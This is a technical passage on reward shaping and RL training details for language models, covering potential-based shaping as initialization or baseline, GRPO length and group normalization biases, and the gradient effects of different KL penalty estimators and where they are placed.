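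Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and $R$ carries no information about which are right, so the first term is 1 bit. If the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics the steps nearly determine the answer, so the third term is close to zero and the bound is about 0.53 bits. For an agent that can recover from a bad search or fail after a series of sensible ones, the third term might be 0.5 bits, which would lower the bound to about 0.03 bits. The bound drops to zero if the verifier can predict the outcome from a superficial cue without checking any steps.

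The bound cannot exceed 1 bit, which is enough to tell whether a solution contains a mistake, but not which of ten steps is wrong. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why the trained verifiers located mistakes so well in mathematics. The verifiers could probably already check individual steps to some extent, and training on outcomes made them do it more carefully.

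## Can training end up elsewhere even when the optimal policy is unchanged?

The added-return test compares optimal policies, but training stops long before it reaches one, so two token rewards with the same optimal policy can produce different models. The test also assumes that the training code follows the gradient of the stated objective, and widely used code often does not.

### Shaping as a different starting point

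Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values. After each action, it moves that action's entry towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts from the values $Q_0(s,a)$ with one that receives no shaping and starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. If both have the same experiences, they change every entry by the same amount at every step.

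In the shop example, let all $Q_0$ be zero, and let the potential be 0 at the prompt and 1.4 after "Yes". When the shaped learner chooses "Yes", it receives a reward of 1.4. The other learner receives no reward, but its Q-values in the next state start at 1.4, so it makes the same update. Within any state, the two Q-tables differ by the same amount for every action. Both learners therefore act alike under any action-selection rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, as nearly all rules in use do.

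Shaping thus changes where learning starts but not the optimal policy. A learner whose Q-values start too low may take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time. Starting them too high is much safer in environments without randomness.

When training has several possible stable outcomes, shaping can also change which one it reaches by changing the path it takes. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) had two agents play a game in which coordinating gives a reward of 10, failing to coordinate gives -10, and a safe option gives 5. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random shaping rewards, they learned to coordinate more often because the rewards changed what they explored. They never settled on failing to coordinate, which is not an equilibrium with or without shaping.

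Shaping can also slow learning. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) gave agents playing Montezuma's Revenge extra rewards for following written instructions, which they describe as potential-based. These rewards helped plain PPO but slowed down agents that already explored well. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the agents being rewarded for behavior that only partly matched an instruction.

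### A potential as a baseline

PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each token in proportion to the credit it receives. In the standard form, the credit is the sum $G_t$ of all rewards from that token onward:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before token $t$. If there is no discounting and the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. Shaping therefore replaces $G_t$ with $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, which makes the potential a baseline. This baseline doesn't change the average update, because $\Phi(s_t)$ is fixed before the model chooses the token, and the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over all possible next tokens is zero.

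It does change the noise. Suppose the model chooses between a good token worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, each with probability 0.5, and one parameter (the log-odds) controls the choice:

| Potential before the choice | Update after the good token | Update after the bad token | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
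| −5 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

A potential equal to the expected reward removes the noise in this case. A potential of −5 makes the noise eleven times as large as with no potential, so training needs 121 times as many samples to reach the same precision.

PPO already subtracts a baseline, the prediction of its value network, and builds its advantages from terms of the form $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. Adding shaping rewards changes these terms in the same way as adding $\Phi$ to the network's predictions. Shaped PPO therefore behaves like unshaped PPO with a value network that starts from $\hat V + \Phi$, which is the counterpart of Wiewiora's result. A good potential helps most while the network's predictions are still inaccurate.

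Algorithms that give every token the same credit, such as basic GRPO, ignore how the reward is divided, so shaping doesn't help them.

### Rewards assigned in hindsight

The full gradient multiplies every token's $\nabla \log \pi$ by the total reward of the response, but crediting each token only with later rewards gives the same gradient on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows why for the KL penalty. The penalties on earlier tokens are fixed by the time the model chooses token $t$, so they act as a baseline and their contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Leaving them out removes almost half of the terms and much of the noise.

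This argument fails if an earlier reward depends on later text. The shortcut then omits

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) \sum_{j<t} r_j\Big]$$

which is no longer zero in general. For an extreme case, wait until a response is finished and then put its whole score on the first token. Every total is unchanged, so the response passes the added-return test. But no reward arrives after the first token, so later tokens get no signal from the score.

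The table shows where such training settles in the shop example with $\beta = 1$, assuming exact updates. The last column gives the original objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty:

| Where the score goes | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes, until noon" | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| All on the first token | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Twice the score on the first token, minus the score on the last | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

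With the score on the first token, the model learns to begin with "Yes" but not to add the closing time. After "Yes", it still continues with "until noon" 40% of the time, as the reference model does. In the last row, the totals are still correct, but the final choice earns the negative of the score, so training teaches the model to leave out the closing time. The objective ends up no higher than before training.

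Real methods have milder versions of this problem. In the earlier example, Attention Based Credit gives "until noon" a lead of 1.5 over stopping, where the true gap is 1. Mean-centered step scores reward padding for the same reason. A developer can avoid the bias by computing each reward only from the text up to that token, or by crediting every token with the full total, which gives up the token-level signal.

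### Discounts and division by length

With a discount below 1, equal totals no longer guarantee the same optimal policy, because moving a reward earlier makes it worth more. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token response. The same reward spread evenly over the tokens is worth 0.63. A discount also shrinks late penalties, so a model that can't find the right answer is penalized less if it takes longer to give a wrong one.

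GRPO has a similar bias without any discount. It gives each response in a group the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and then divides the response's contribution to the loss by its length. Take a group with two correct and two wrong answers, one of each with 100 tokens and one with 1,000. The advantages are +1 and −1. After the division, each token gets a weight of +0.01 in the short correct answer, +0.001 in the long correct one, −0.001 in the long wrong one and −0.01 in the short wrong one. The update therefore favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

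A model that always answers a question correctly gets no further updates on it, because all the advantages are zero. Dividing by length doesn't change this endpoint, but on questions the model mostly fails, it trains the model to give longer wrong answers.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that this bias may partly explain why responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It also found that several open-source PPO implementations divide by response length in the same way. Its fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and drops the division by the standard deviation.

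Some evidence supports the mechanism. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method that has the same bias. Models that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than models that learned only from correct ones. The effect on accuracy is less clear. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat its comparisons of correct and incorrect training samples and found the same performance trends. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer without becoming more accurate.

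### Normalizing within a group

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much each prompt counts. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When a single log-odds parameter controls success, GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma$, while Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, has an update proportional to $\sigma^2$. Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time therefore gets an update 19% as large as one that it solves half the time, compared with 44% under GRPO.

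With large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts instead of the sum of $p$. Both sums are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they can lead to different policies when getting better at one prompt means getting worse at another, as may happen in a network of limited size.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measured the difference in a simulation with 6,000 independent prompts and realistic difficulties. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO, compared with 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The shift is fairly small, although GRPO moved faster on the hardest prompts.

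Normalization matters more when there are extra rewards. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, only the extra rewards differ. Suppose four wrong answers have length bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Normalization turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as large as the advantages for being right or wrong. Making the bonus smaller does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. An extra reward that is the same for every response disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean.

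Subtracting the group's average reward per step from every step can also undo shaping that passes the test. This is the mistake that led to PURE's one-step answers. When the average is positive, a longer response loses more in total, even if its shaping rewards sum to zero.

### Where the KL penalty goes

The KL divergence is an average over all possible responses, so training code has to estimate it from samples. Write $\rho$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The three common estimators are

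$$k_1 = \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\rho} - 1 + \rho$$

$k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the exact divergence on the policy's own samples. $k_3$ is popular because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than $k_1$.

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a correct update. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs, so the gradient has two parts:

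$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the code adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it, it computes only the first part. If it subtracts the penalty from the reward, it computes only the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the MATH problems with four of the resulting combinations:

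| Estimator and placement | Average update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best results |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero, so it only adds noise | Unstable in many runs |
| $k_2$ in the loss | Correct | Not included |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | Gradient of the reversed divergence | Stable, with weaker results |

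Using $k_3$ in the reward may fail so badly because it can penalize a token that the policy already makes less likely than the reference model does. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.1. The log-ratio is −2.3, so $k_1$ adds a bonus of $2.3\beta$ whenever the token appears, which raises its probability back up. But $k_3$ is 6.7, which counts as a penalty and lowers the probability further.

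With $k_3$ in the loss, training penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. When each response is a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - R(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An added return that is the same for every response still has no effect, because $\lambda$ rises by the same amount. The solution itself can be quite different, as the three equally likely responses A, B and C show:

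| Response | Reward | Intended, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 1 | Intended, β = 0.1 | Reversed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.993 | 0.906 |
| B | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.032 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.062 |

At $\beta = 1$ the two policies are nearly the same, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the reversed penalty makes the worst response about 700 times as likely as intended.

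Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH stayed close to the reference, the correct penalty and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar rewards at the same divergence. When they trained the model to imitate a much larger one that it initially differed from, the correct update steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced it.

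Shah and colleagues report a clearer advantage for the correct penalty, even without such a large gap between the models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. But they compared the penalties at the same $\beta$, not at the same divergence, and lowering $\beta$ improved performance with either penalty. Some of the advantage may therefore come from $k_1$ restraining the model less.

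### Penalties on later tokens

Putting the penalty in the loss token by token introduces another error. Each token affects which text follows, and so how much penalty later tokens incur, but a token-by-token loss ignores this. In the shop example, continuing optimally after "Yes" earns 1.644 on average and incurs 0.121 in KL penalty. A token-by-token loss leaves out that penalty, and so raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.838 instead of 0.821. The error is small here, but it can be larger in a long response because the loss leaves out many later penalties.

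This also qualifies a result in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025), which proves that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss give the same gradient. For a whole response, this holds only if the code adds up the tokens' log-ratios before squaring. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately leaves that token's effect on later penalties out of the gradient.

Some developers knowingly accept the error. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) omits the noisier part of the gradient and states that its update therefore optimizes a modified objective.

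Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, identifies a related mismatch in methods that solve a small KL-penalized problem at every token, using the advantages of the policy that generated the samples. Each solution is divided by its own normalizing constant. Multiplying the solutions along a response gives the optimal policy for the whole response only if the product of these constants is the same for every response. This condition is the added-return test, with the logarithms of the constants as the added rewards.

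### Samples from an older policy

Training code often updates the policy several times on the same batch, or while other machines are still writing responses with an earlier version. An exact correction for this would weight token $t$ by the product of the probability ratios between the new and old policies for all tokens up to $t$. If each ratio is 1.01, the product after 500 tokens is about 145, so a few samples can dominate the update. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO, like PPO, uses only the current token's ratio, which reduces the noise but adds bias. Clipping that ratio, as PPO does to limit each update, adds more bias.

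The same ratio can also correct the per-token KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of the current to the old probability and differentiates the product. Because the samples come from a fixed old policy, only the ratio accounts for how the current parameters affect each token's frequency, and differentiating it restores the missing part of the gradient. According to the report, the uncorrected $k_3$ is worst for tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives another correction for fresh samples, reporting the value of $k_3$ but using the gradient of $k_2$.

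Neither repair fully corrects for stale responses, because a single token's ratio does not correct for the old policy having also generated the text before it. An imperfect penalty can still help. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with stale samples, training was unstable without a penalty, and both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss stabilized it. Using $k_1$ in the reward again gave better final results.

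### Potentials that change during training

Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential, but developers often want to improve it as training proceeds. Devlin and Kudenko proved that they can. If the agent reaches state $s$ at time $t$ and the next state $s'$ at time $t'$, the shaping reward is

$$\gamma\, \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same number when it leaves, even if the potential function has changed in between. The sum therefore still telescopes, leaving only the potential of the first state, provided that the final potential is zero.

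In a maze experiment, the potentials were drawn at random on every visit and never converged. The agents still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. Wiewiora's equivalence does not extend to this case, because no set of starting values can account for later changes in the potential.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' advice to freeze the *Length Value Model* when using it as a potential. Their advice fits the original theorem, and Devlin and Kudenko's proof extends to a changing potential only if the code subtracts the same value on leaving a state that it added on arrival. If the code instead recomputes both potentials at every token, and an update between tokens raises all potentials by 0.001, a 500-token response loses about 0.5 points because each value subtracted is slightly higher than the one added.

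Scoring each response with a single version of the potential avoids this, but the prompt's potential can still distort training when responses finish at different times. If longer responses finish later, they are scored with newer versions, so length is penalized when the prompt's potential rises from one version to the next. Setting the prompt's potential to zero removes this penalty because each response's shaping rewards then sum to zero under every version.

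Learners that reuse old experience also need to recompute their stored shaping rewards when the potential changes. Otherwise, the reward for entering a state could come from an old version of the potential and the reward for leaving it from a new one. Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential throughout training and recompute all stored shaping rewards after each update.

Even when the shaping rewards are computed correctly, a changing potential can disrupt learning. PPO's value network learns to predict future rewards, including the shaping rewards, so each change in the potential makes its predictions wrong until it adapts. Freezing the potential avoids these errors but prevents it from being improved as the policy changes.
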